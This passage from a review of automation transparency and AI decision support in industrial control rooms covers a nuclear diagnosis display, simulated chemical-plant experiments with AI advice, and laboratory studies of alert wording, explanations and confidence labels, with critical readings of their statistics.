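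Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, consider the model's concepts weak and its levels ambiguous. Designers have put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within one display, so two displays described as reaching level 3 may have little in common. Skraaning and colleagues also consider it premature to call the model validated, since the tests up to 2020 gave mixed results and nearly all involved military tasks (for the tests, see *What laboratory experiments show about the content of alerts and explanations*).

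Another problem is that a tool can show only what is in its model of the plant, and better tests wouldn't change that. In 2003, MISO's software still modelled a failed power line as in service. A three-level display would have shown a goal, reasoning and forecast that were consistent with one another but wrong.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) argue in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* that a display must help people see where a tool's interpretation of the world is wrong, even when the tool cannot detect the error itself. Designers can do this by showing the tool's interpretation next to other evidence, including data the tool doesn't use. For MISO, the display could have listed the lines the software treated as in service beside the latest breaker signals.

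The same paper distinguishes general explanations, which cover how a tool usually turns data into outputs and when it tends to fail, from explanations of the present case. In a control room, most of the general explanation belongs in training, because operators have no time to study it during a leak. The paper also ranks displays by how assertive they are, from showing data, through highlighting and recommending, to interrupting the user and taking over. Filtering counts as at least moderately assertive because it involves a judgement about what matters. Jalaeian and colleagues advise using the least assertive form that will work, since a misleading output can do more harm when it is presented forcefully.

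They drew their 14 design rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners. They have not yet shown that displays following these rules improve decisions.

### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

More disclosure isn't always better. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish two opposite meanings of "transparency". With *seeing-into* transparency, the operator can observe the automation's goals, activities, inner workings and performance. With *seeing-through* transparency, the automation is like a clean window, so the operator deals directly with the task and doesn't notice the technology.

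Bye borrows these terms but redefines the second, "seeing-through transparency", as giving the reasons for a conclusion. The automation therefore remains visible, whereas under the original definition it disappears from view. A specification that required "seeing-through transparency" could be met by either explaining each diagnosis or giving no explanation.

Electronic stability control in cars is a good example of transparency in its original, "seeing-through" sense. It corrects a skid without any action by the driver, who would not benefit from constant updates about the brakes. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX is the counterexample. Skraaning and colleagues treat it as a seeing-through design that depended on the software never needing human intervention. Boeing had considered a light to indicate that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the failure indicator for another system.

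They argue that seeing-into transparency, applied without restraint, would almost certainly overload operators. They suggest a middle way, "translucent" automation, which gives operators a simplified rationale that is good enough to justify relying on an output, without a full understanding of how the software works. Bye's "seeing-through" is closest to this.

The distinction is useful for classifying designs but doesn't help much in creating them. Skraaning and colleagues found no guidance on when to choose either kind and no fully developed method for designing translucent automation. Computer scientists' methods for explaining AI don't fill this gap, because most are meant for developers rather than for the people who use the results.

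The original seeing-through approach is ruled out for advisory outputs, because an operator can't accept or reject a diagnosis if the tool is invisible. It is also unsafe for a model that filters or ranks alarms in the background and might hide an important one, because invisibility is safe only if the software almost never fails or its failures do no harm.

### A nuclear display designed this way

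Cho and Lee, of South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST), combined the decision ladder with the NRC's four stages of operator response to identify seven kinds of information an operator needs before choosing a procedure. The table applies these to the Idaho leak.

| Information | What it would be in the leak | When the operator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notice of an abnormal condition | Always |
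| Diagnostic result | "Leak in demineralizer loop", with the procedure's number | Always |
| Diagnostic candidates | Other possible causes, each with a confidence level | On request |
| Diagnostic reasons | The systems and readings that contributed most | Coloured plant diagram on the screen; readings and trends on request |
| Trip margin time | Time left until the reactor trips | Time on the screen; the readings behind it on request |
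| Entry conditions | Which conditions for opening the procedure are true | Always; live values on request |
| Signal validation | Readings that may come from a faulty sensor | Only when there is a fault; details on request |

"Always" applies once the diagnosis screen is open. When the software detects a problem, a button in the navigation bar lights up, and the operator decides when to press it. On Jalaeian and colleagues' scale, this is highlighting rather than interrupting. It fits the NRC's guideline against needless interruptions, but an operator handling a flood of alarms might not press the button for some time.

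The screen shows the diagnosis first, then the time left, the cause, and the evidence for checking it. When the operator selects any item, its live readings and trends appear in a shared panel, so the operator never has to leave the screen. Manzey and colleagues' participants readily checked alarms when they could, so this access to readings and trends may be the design's most valuable feature.

Cho and Lee list several candidate causes because different faults in a nuclear plant produce overlapping symptoms. Suppose the model gives a 55% chance that the fault is in the demineralizer loop and a 40% chance that it is in a pipe upstream. A single diagnosis would hide the second possibility. With a list, the operator can select the second candidate, and the rest of the screen then shows its reasons and entry conditions. If both causes lead to the same procedure, the operator can open it at once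 and decide afterwards which valve to close.

Some methods also state how reliable the list is. The software in *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a study of railway equipment, returns a short list of faults designed to include the true one 99% of the time, which the study recommends over a single answer. That rate holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set up the method. Railway maintenance staff also have longer to read a list than an operator with three minutes. Cho and Lee's display attaches a confidence level to each candidate but not to the list as a whole.

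Judged against the theory, the design also has some weaknesses. The confidence levels are hidden until the operator asks for them, so a 55% diagnosis and a 99% one look the same at first glance. The seven kinds of information don't include how often the model's past diagnoses were right, or a warning when no known fault fits the readings. Warnings about faulty sensors appear in grey, which is easy to overlook. When there are no warnings, the operator can't tell whether the sensors are healthy or the validation has missed a faulty one.

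The entry conditions are the best check on the diagnosis because they come from the plant's written procedures. Comparing a reading with a setpoint doesn't need AI. Cho and Lee associate every element of the display with an AI model, but it would be safer to keep the entry conditions separate, so that one faulty model couldn't produce both a wrong diagnosis and its apparent confirmation.

The paper describes a display design but does not test it with operators, so its claims that the display reduces mental load and strengthens situation awareness are predictions. Cho and Lee plan to connect the display to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response times and diagnostic accuracy.

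### Language models and nuclear reliability

Bye doubts that any display could make a language model reliable enough to be trusted on its own. AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, which means 60,000 errors per million answers, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. (Bye writes "10E-6", which literally means ten in a million.)

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since one is a share of wrong answers and the other a failure rate for a safety function. Wrong advice does harm only if the crew follows it and the plant's other protection fails. If a crew followed one wrong answer in ten and the automatic protection failed once in 1,000 demands, the combined figure would be:

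0.06 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 6 in a million

That is much closer to the target, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the crew and the protection system. The calculation also assumes the crew catches nine wrong answers in ten, however convincing they are. If persuasive explanations cut that to five in ten, the result would be 30 in a million.

Bye partly accepts this kind of reasoning. He considers an AI system acceptable if engineers limit its inputs and outputs, and if the safety case rests on conventional systems that work without it. But he rejects a lower standard for AI. Whatever technology a system uses, he thinks a plant should first establish who will use its output and for what, then set the requirements, and then test the whole system with its users.

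That order matters when choosing whether a language model should offer hypotheses or a final diagnosis. If operators use the model to suggest causes they might have overlooked, a wrong suggestion only takes time to check, but if they use it for the diagnosis, a wrong answer can send them to the wrong procedure. An accuracy of 94% might be good enough for suggesting causes but is far too low for diagnosis.

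Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", deliberately mixing good and bad advice to keep operators alert. But this would add false alarms. If half the advice were deliberately bad, its positive predictive value could not exceed 50%, and operators with other work to do might reasonably stop reading it.

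## What experiments on a simulated chemical plant found

Cho and Lee have yet to test their display with operators, but a team from Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partners such as Hugin Expert, a Danish software company, has tried a similar one on people. The team built a control room for a simulated formaldehyde plant and compared four ways of presenting alarms, procedures and AI advice. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The team's other papers analyse the same participants, so their findings don't independently confirm one another.

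### The task, the participants and the four displays

Each participant had three screens: an overview of the plant, detailed diagrams of its sections, and a support display with the alarm list and trend graphs. The plant had 80 alarms, including some deliberate nuisance alarms (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*).

The 92 participants (36 women and 56 men) had an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with some PhD candidates and professors. They watched a five-minute video, had 30 to 45 minutes of training, and then worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each, always in this order:

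- **Valve scenario.** The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank fails and nitrogen stops flowing in. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure drops and the tank could implode. The participant has to set the nitrogen valve by hand.
- **Backup scenario.** The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and turn down the pump in the meantime.
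- **Reactor scenario.** A temperature controller fails, the reactor starts to heat up and alarms flood in. Only a worker out in the plant can repair the cooling, so the participant has to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until the 18 minutes are up.

The team divided the participants into four groups of 23.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
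| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each group differs from the one above it in a single feature, so the effect of the AI is the difference between groups 3 and 4. The difference between groups 1 and 4 also includes any effects of the colours and the on-screen procedures.

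Amazu and colleagues call the coloured list "alarm rationalisation" and expected it to filter out unimportant alarms. But the only change they describe is colouring alarms by priority, with yellow for low, orange for medium and red for high. The experiment therefore tests a much smaller change than the plant-wide reviews that the alarm standards call for.

### How the AI works

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) explains the AI's two parts in detail. One is a *dynamic influence diagram*, a network that links flows, pressures and valve positions by probabilities and includes the possible actions and the cost of each outcome. It is "dynamic" because it repeats the network for a series of future moments to predict how the plant will behave. Engineers built it from the physical equations of the process, so they can inspect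 how it reaches its results in a way they can't with a neural network.

The diagram detects a fault and then scores each possible action:

expected utility of an action = sum, over the possible states of the plant, of (probability of the state × value of taking that action in that state)

The software recommends the action with the highest score. Acting can be worthwhile even when there is probably no fault, as with alarms that are usually false. If ignoring a real nitrogen failure would be 50 times as bad as switching to manual, the software recommends switching when the chance of failure is 10%. An operator who sees only the recommendation may well assume that the fault is likely.

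The diagram works with ranges of values, so it can recommend a range for a valve setting but not an exact number. A second program, trained separately for each type of fault, supplies the number. It learned by *reinforcement learning*: it tried out actions on the process and received a higher reward the closer it kept the process to its target. As a safety check, the display shows the exact number only if it falls within the diagram's range. If the diagram recommends 4 to 5 and the program outputs 5.3, the participant sees "4 to 5".

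A suggestion box on the support display, beside the full on-screen procedures, showed the cause of the predicted failure, its possible consequences, a shortened procedure adapted to the current state of the plant, and the setting to enter. This advice could appear before any alarm sounded. A button blinked when the advice changed. Participants clicked it to accept the advice and then changed the setting themselves.

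The published descriptions of the box mention no probability for the diagnosis, so the experiment can't show how people use a confidence figure. The style of the advice also stayed the same throughout (for experiments that varied it, see *What laboratory experiments show about the content of alerts and explanations*).

### Speed, alarms and failures

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups step by step, using data from 87 participants. The table lists the main differences.

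| Change | Valve scenario | Backup scenario | Reactor scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured alarms (group 2 against 1) | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures; control kept for longer |
| On-screen procedures (3 against 2) | Faster response | Fewer very good and very poor results | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI advice (4 against 3) | Fewer alarms; faster reaction and recovery | Fewer alarms; faster reaction and recovery; milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

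The AI clearly made people faster when the problem was in the tank, but it did not significantly change the failure rate in any scenario. Nearly everyone succeeded in the valve scenario anyway, which left little to improve. In the reactor scenario, where most people failed, the AI group if anything lost control sooner (p = 0.06). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

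The analysis includes 96 such tests, so about five would give p-values below 0.05 by chance even if none of the changes had any effect. The AI's effect on reaction and recovery times (p-values below 0.0005) remains significant after a strict correction for this, but the effect of coloured alarms on failures in the reactor scenario (p = 0.034) does not. The alarm effect is plausible, since colours should help most when there are many alarms, but it needs to be replicated.

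Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with the AI in both tank scenarios, but they graded performance there by recovery time, so the better performance and the faster recovery are the same apparent benefit counted twice.

The reason the AI group was faster is less clear. The clock started when the fault began, and the AI could report the fault before an alarm sounded. Much of the gain could have come from this earlier warning rather than from the diagnosis or advice. A fifth group given only an equally early warning would have separated these effects. The distinction matters to a plant deciding what to buy, because a simple early warning is much easier to build and check than a system that recommends valve settings.

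The 2025 analysis also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. They disagree about the AI in the hardest scenario.

| Estimated chance of success | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup scenario, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Backup scenario, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reactor scenario, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
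| Reactor scenario, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third of four in the reactor scenario by the Bayesian network's estimates, and first by the regression's. The rankings probably differ because the regression treats the group as a single number from 1 to 4, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from one group to the next. The Bayesian network's estimates can rise and then fall, so they are probably the better guide to the ranking. In them, the improvement over group 1 came with the coloured alarms, and part of it disappeared when the procedures moved on screen and the AI was introduced. All of these percentages are rough, because each group had only 21 to 23 people.

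### Why the advice failed in the reactor scenario

Abbas and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning program controlled the reactor by changing the cooling setting constantly, in a wave-like pattern. A person who is also dealing with a flood of alarms and a call to the supervisor can't adjust it that often, and participants followed the suggested values less closely in the reactor scenario than in the tank scenarios.

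They still treat the program's settings as the ideal response, and suggest either letting the software act once the operator agrees or accounting for human delay in its calculations. Accounting for delay seems more important for advisory outputs. A setting that works only if someone enters it immediately and changes it again a few seconds later is bad advice for an operator, however well it performs in a simulation. A steady setting that kept the reactor slightly further from its target might have saved more reactors.

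### Workload, awareness and the body's responses

Abbas and colleagues compared two groups using on-screen procedures, one with the AI and one without. They report 47 participants in total, but the two group sizes they list add up to 48. People with the AI reported a lower workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The advantage was less clear during the alarm flood, when the AI group's reported workload rose.

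The paper's abstract and conclusion report that situation awareness increased with the AI, but its results show lower scores on both measures the team used. The scores are better evidence than the abstract or conclusion, so the AI may have lowered awareness, though neither measure is good enough to settle the question.

For one measure, SPAM, the researchers asked participants questions during the scenario. They asked the groups without AI which alarm to check first and why a particular alarm had gone off. They asked the AI group what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do. The AI group's questions tested whether participants had read the AI's suggestion, not whether they understood the plant. The AI group could also get its first question in the second minute, while the others usually got theirs around the sixth.

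The other measure, SART, is a self-rating questionnaire. Amazu and colleagues calculate it so that a higher score means better awareness. Abbas and colleagues print a formula that subtracts a person's available attention from the demands of the situation, so a lower score would mean better awareness. The formula may only be a misprint, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether awareness went up or down.

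The physical measurements are a little more consistent. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 people without the AI and 21 with it. Pupils were 5 to 9% smaller in the AI group (p = 0.003), which usually indicates less mental effort. However, pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the AI group was looking at a different part of the screen.

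The AI group's heart rate was also 7 to 9 beats a minute lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.148), and neither skin temperature nor sweating differed reliably. The later analysis does not support Abbas and colleagues' interpretation of the lower heart rate as a possible sign of reduced stress.

Less effort could mean that the AI took over tedious searching or that people had stopped checking, so it isn't necessarily an improvement. Eye tracking didn't settle which explanation was right. During critical alarms, people with the AI looked mostly at the suggestion box and the controls, with longer fixations and smaller eye movements. They may have been concentrating well, or they may have stopped looking at the rest of the plant.

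### How people used the suggestion box

Participants differed greatly, which the average does not show. Some followed the AI alone, some used only the on-screen procedures, and others checked one against the other. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that researchers watching the sessions also saw many of the AI group fall back on the familiar procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to go through the full procedure.

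Several people did not notice a suggestion straight away, and others skipped crucial steps in it. The worst trouble came from the overlap between the suggestion box and the procedures. Both covered the same actions, but people who tried to follow them together sometimes thought they conflicted, and some then stopped using the AI altogether. A plant could avoid much of this by marking the AI's shortened steps inside the full procedure, so that operators can see what the AI left out.

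The same paper recommends delaying AI suggestions so that operators try their own judgement first. This might well protect their skills and reduce blind reliance, but the team didn't test it, and operators would lose the early notice that may explain the AI's main benefit. It would make more sense to show the warning immediately and the recommended action only when the operator clicks for it.

Button design also matters, even when the advice is good. One participant pressed "Emergency Shutdown" while trying to close a diagram, because both buttons were blue.

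Participants also rated the support they received on a five-point scale. For help in telling priorities apart, people with white alarms gave average scores of 2.8 in the valve scenario and 2.2 in the reactor scenario, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 from people with coloured alarms and the same paper procedures. In the backup scenario, the group with coloured alarms also rated the procedures higher (4.6 against 4.1), although both groups had the same booklet. The colours may have made the booklet easier to use by helping people find the right page, or the better display may have made people feel more positive about everything. The second possibility is a reason to be careful with ratings of AI tools.

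### Which behaviours went with a correct response

The 2025 analysis also looked for behaviour in the plant's records that could show when someone was about to fail. Plants already log alarms and operator actions, so this approach would not need eye trackers or questionnaires.

The number of alarms was the best indicator in the Bayesian network, followed by the scenario. The number of alarms acknowledged, the number of plant diagrams opened and the response time each added a little. The group a person belonged to added almost nothing, and reaction time added nothing. This weakens the case for the AI, since a faster first reaction was one of its clearest effects. However, most failures happened in the reactor scenario, where the AI didn't speed up reactions, so quick reactions might still matter for other faults.

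The model correctly predicted success or failure in 89.5% of cases, but always predicting success would have been right in about 72%. The model also missed about 22% of failures.

"Prediction" is also too strong a word for this. The researchers counted alarms over the whole scenario, including any that went off after the participant had lost control, and an overheating reactor sets off alarms. In the reactor scenario, "response time" was roughly how long the participant had kept the temperature under control, so it partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict. To warn a supervisor in time, a model would have to use data from only the first few minutes.

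Abbas and colleagues tried something closer to this with a different model, which analysed the records second by second and identified failures in the reactor scenario with 95.8% accuracy, often well in advance. They determined which of the model's three internal states meant "failure" by comparing the states with the actual outcomes, so the accuracy needs to be confirmed on new people.

In the regression, people who opened more plant diagrams failed less often. People with the AI opened fewer diagrams, which Abbas and colleagues took as a sign that the AI had made the task simpler. If people open diagrams to check the state of the plant, opening fewer could equally be an early sign of automation bias. This is only a suspicion, because the difference between the groups was not significant in the 2025 analysis, but a plant could easily track how many diagrams its operators open after installing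 a tool.

When the researchers added questionnaire answers to the regression, people who rated their own awareness higher and their workload lower were less likely to have failed. But they gave those ratings after each scenario, so failing probably lowered how they rated their awareness.

### What the experiment could not test

The participants knew chemical engineering but had little familiarity with control rooms. Those Abbas and colleagues compared rated theirs at 2 out of 5 on average. Novices probably gain more from step-by-step advice than experienced operators, who may already know what to do and have habits that the advice interrupts. Among six participants whom Abbas and colleagues examined closely, the one most familiar with the industry used the procedures and the one least familiar followed the AI. Six people are far too few to establish anything, but this difference is a good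 reason to test working crews (see *What simulator studies with working operators found*).

Everyone also did the scenarios in the same order, from easy to hard. By the reactor scenario they had more practice and were more tired, so the experiment can't separate the effects of practice and fatigue from the effect of difficulty.

A bigger gap is that the researchers never planned for the AI to be wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated its settings as optimal and recorded any departure from them as the participant's error. The designers had also built the AI for these three scenarios, so nobody faced a fault it didn't recognise. The best strategy was to follow the box's recommendations as quickly as possible, and someone who did so without thinking would have scored as well as someone who checked every step. The experiment can show that people do some things faster with good advice, but not whether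 they would have caught bad advice, which the rules on certainty and explanation are meant to help them do.

Adding one wrong answer would help, but it wouldn't show how reliance develops. Suppose an AI tool is wrong in 1 of 20 diagnoses. A participant who sees three diagnoses in an afternoon has only a 14% chance of seeing a mistake (1 − 0.95³), whereas an operator who sees 100 over a year is almost certain to see several. Some operators will lose confidence after the first wrong diagnosis, while others will have seen months of correct ones by then and may have stopped checking them.

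To find out, researchers would have to test the same people over many sessions with a tool that is usually right, and insert mistakes into its advice in both early and late sessions. They would also need to record whether people look at the evidence before accepting the advice, because agreement with correct advice doesn't show whether anyone checked it.

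## What laboratory experiments show about the content of alerts and explanations

The chemical-plant experiments tested one style of AI advice and did not include deliberately wrong advice. Other laboratory experiments varied the length of alerts, the reasons given and the confidence shown, and several did include deliberately wrong advice. Most of their participants were students or people recruited online, so the results are better evidence of how displays affect people in general than of how they affect operators.

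The experiments measure three outcomes, which summaries of this research often merge. The table shows what a researcher might ask about each outcome after the Idaho leak warning.

| Outcome | Question |
|---|---|
| Understanding the message | Which loop does the warning name? |
| Understanding the situation | How fast is the tank level falling, and how long until the reactor trips? |
| Deciding correctly when the advice is wrong | If the leak is really upstream of the demineralizer, does the operator notice? |

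Understanding an alert does not guarantee that an operator knows what is wrong in the plant. An operator can correctly understand the message "leak in demineralizer loop" even when the leak is somewhere else.

### Leaving out what the listener already knows

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether people can understand deliberately incomplete alerts. Their 114 participants watched a grid of 24 numbers, such as battery charge and altitude, for four delivery drones, and had to click any number that became critical. The numbers did not flash or change colour when this happened. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems.

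A briefing before each scene covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. A voice assistant then gave alerts. For 56 participants, it announced all problems in the order they arose, each in full ("drone 3, battery low"), until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. For the other 58, a planning program determined which problems the assistant mentioned, when, and in how much detail.

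The planner works from an estimate of what the listener expects. In simplified form, it scores each possible alert like this:

value of an alert = ln(probability that the listener picks the right problem) − cost of saying it

Suppose drone 3's battery fails, and "battery low" could refer to drone 2 or drone 3. Naming the drone removes the doubt, but the message takes longer to say, which adds 0.4 to the penalty in this invented example.

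| Listener | Chance of picking drone 3 after "battery low" | Value of "battery low" | Value of "drone 3, battery low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects drone 3's battery to fail | 90% | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Has no expectation | 50% | −0.69 | −0.40 |

Each listener gets the alert with the higher value, which is the short one for the first listener and the full one for the second. The real planner applies the same method to a whole sequence of alerts, because each second spent on one delays the next. It can also omit problems, and it announced only 55% of those that the briefing had covered.

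| | Planner | Full alerts in order |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected, well-briefed scenes | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems detected, poorly briefed scenes | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Unbriefed problems announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Late problems announced | 83.2% | None |
| Late problems detected | 89.5% | 47.3% |

The planner's advantage was limited to the poorly briefed scenes; the 3.3-point difference in the well-briefed scenes was not statistically significant. Participants also rated the planner helpful in more scenes (93% versus 84%) and did not find the task more demanding.

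The experiment doesn't establish that alerts should be shorter, because the planner differed from the other assistant in its choice of problems, its timing and its wording all at once. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the wording. Across the 20 scenes, the planner fitted in 49 messages and the other assistant 40, a modest gain, although a short message could also cover several problems. The choice of problems looks more important, because the other assistant used its time on the first ones to arise, including many that participants already expected, and never reached the late ones. An assistant that chose problems as the planner did but always named the drone might have done nearly as well.

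The comparison also made a benefit easier to show than it would be with an ordinary alarm list, which isn't limited by speaking time and keeps later entries on the screen. The result is more relevant to an alarm flood, when an operator who reads the list from the top may never reach the alarm that matters.

### How well people understood the short alerts

Participants found a matching problem after 95.3% of the planner's short alerts and 97.9% of its full ones. This is good evidence that they understood the messages, but the figure for short alerts slightly overstates their understanding because, if "battery low" applied to two drones, clicking either one counted as success. Participants found both in only 70% of such cases.

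Das and colleagues also report that the first click after a short alert was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29% for someone relying only on the literal words. However, participants could see the readings, so anyone who heard "battery low" could pick the lowest of four battery figures without remembering the briefing. Prior knowledge did play some part. Among the readings an alert could refer to, participants had 58% higher odds of clicking first on one they had expected to become critical, after adjusting for the value displayed.

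Short alerts saved about half a second. They took 1.7 seconds to say on average, compared with 2.8 for full ones, but participants spent roughly half of that difference working out what the alert referred to. Half a second matters in a 17-second scene but hardly at all to an operator with eight minutes to stop a tank overflowing, and showing the equipment's name on a screen takes no speaking time. The planner also puts unexpected problems first, which would help a control room more than leaving out names.

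Better detection did not come with a reliably better understanding of the situation. After each scene, participants marked which of the 24 readings had become critical, and the two groups made about the same amount of error. One person who used the planner wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Participants may never have formed an overall picture, or they may have formed one and lost it within seconds. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but either would be a problem for an operator who has to brief the next shift.

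The planner's task was much easier than it would be in a plant because the assistant was always truthful and had exact information about what the briefing had covered. Control-room software would have to infer what the operator had noticed, perhaps from which screens were open, and would sometimes be wrong. An operator who had missed the first alarm would then hear "level still falling" and not know which tank it meant. If the software gave no message because it inferred that the operator already knew, the lack of a message would look the same as a failure to detect the problem.

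The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were not selected for monitoring experience. They had no other duties and received no feedback on how well they did. Operators know their plant far better, which should help them fill in what a short alert leaves out, but they face thousands of possible readings instead of 24.

### Showing reasons when the advice may be wrong

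*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports the best-documented experiment that included wrong advice. In it, 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone and a robot boat, for each of 200 missions. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, weighted differently for each mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could change any of the three.

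A program called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles for each mission and was wrong in 25% of missions. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its choice or take the other vehicle. For 100 missions, they saw a low-transparency display, which showed only how much importance the program gave each factor. For the other 100, they saw a high-transparency display, which also showed how the program had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions it had included. If the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

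These are the results for the 64 participants who saw no confidence information:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Participants with the fuller display were faster and more accurate, and reported a lower workload. Their accuracy improved almost entirely because they accepted more of the program's correct recommendations. The display showed them the evidence they needed to catch the program's mistakes, but they still followed about a quarter of its wrong recommendations.

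Overall accuracy across the first two rows was about 82% with the low-transparency display and 86.5% with the other display. The same people had chosen correctly 84% of the time in practice missions without advice. So advice with little explanation made them about two seconds faster but apparently no more accurate than they had been without it. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and participants were still learning the task.

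An earlier experiment from the same research group found a similar pattern. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a program that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. More detail about its calculations stopped people from needlessly rejecting the less reliable program's good advice, but not from accepting the more reliable program's bad advice. This is discouraging for control rooms, because a plant would probably buy only a tool that was usually right, and operators would then have good reason to check it less.

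More transparent displays can also make people worse at catching wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent display rejected less of it. A detailed chart may make a recommendation look carefully worked out, even to people who don't read the chart.

Reminding people to check doesn't seem to correct misplaced trust. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the program showed participants a reminder to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust in it was inappropriate. These reminders did not improve accuracy, although a more transparent display again did. This result is relevant to companies that plan to meet the AI Act's requirement on automation bias with a warning message.

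### Confidence labels that people used without benefit

The other 67 participants in the 2024 experiment saw each recommendation labeled to show whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Half the recommendations carried each label. Participants had learned that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%, and the recommendations were right at those rates.

The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Tatasciore and colleagues could nevertheless see that participants were using them:

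| Display | Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | Somewhat confident | 85% | 74% |
| | Highly confident | 89% | 62% |
| High transparency | Somewhat confident | 89% | 75% |
| | Highly confident | 93% | 67% |

People agreed more with the program's high-confidence recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. With the low-transparency display, they followed 38% of the wrong high-confidence recommendations and 26% of the wrong ones labelled "somewhat confident". The reasons shown on the high-transparency display did not significantly reduce this effect. Calibration is therefore not enough to make a confidence figure useful, although an uncalibrated figure would presumably be worse.

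Accurate labels may have helped so little because someone who can't check the advice should accept it at both 90% and 60% reliability, since it is more likely to be right than wrong in either case. The label changes the best decision only if it prompts people to check more effectively. A 2006 study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, found that confidence information did reduce automation bias. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so the best response was usually to do the opposite. Some pilots always did the opposite, and so rejected low-confidence advice even when it was right.

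A plant could apply the same test before adding a percentage to a screen. The figure helps operators only if they would act differently at different values, for example if they would isolate the demineralizer loop at 90% but send someone to check it at 60%.

Changing the format in which a program shows its confidence probably wouldn't help much. In two experiments cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an imperfect program. The program's certainty was shown as a rating, as odds or as a percentage, and none of these formats led people to use the program better. However, participants in the vehicle experiment had no other task. Confidence labels might be more useful to a busy operator who has to choose which of several diagnoses to check. Likelihood alarms seem to help people make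 that kind of choice.

### After the tool has made a mistake

Participants in the vehicle experiment learned after every mission whether the program had been right, but the analysis did not examine how a recent mistake affected their next decision. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tracked trust from one trial to the next. Over 40 trials, 75 people tried to recognise an image seen earlier, received the program's recommendation, gave a final answer, and then rated their trust in the program.

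A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. There was weaker evidence that it also lowered trust more when the person had been right before seeing the advice. People seemed to judge the program partly by the consequences of its mistake, which are a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes. If so, a false diagnosis that led to a reactor trip would damage operators' trust much more than one they dismissed in time, although both are equally strong evidence against the tool.

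People who trust a tool less do not necessarily use it less. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised use. Researchers who measure only trust could therefore misjudge how operators will behave after an error.

### Mistakes that an explanation can't reveal

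Short's own experiments involved deciding whether to close a school because of snow. In the first, 208 people received forecasts that were right 70% or 90% of the time, and some also saw the data behind them. When a forecast was wrong, it was because weather is hard to predict, so the data still agreed with it. In the second, with 163 people, the program had made a calculation error that the data could reveal.

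More reliable forecasts increased trust, use and accuracy. Showing people the data had less effect, and Short found only a trend towards it helping most when the forecasts were less reliable. The students and volunteers also relied on the 90% forecasts less than they should have, which is the opposite of automation bias.

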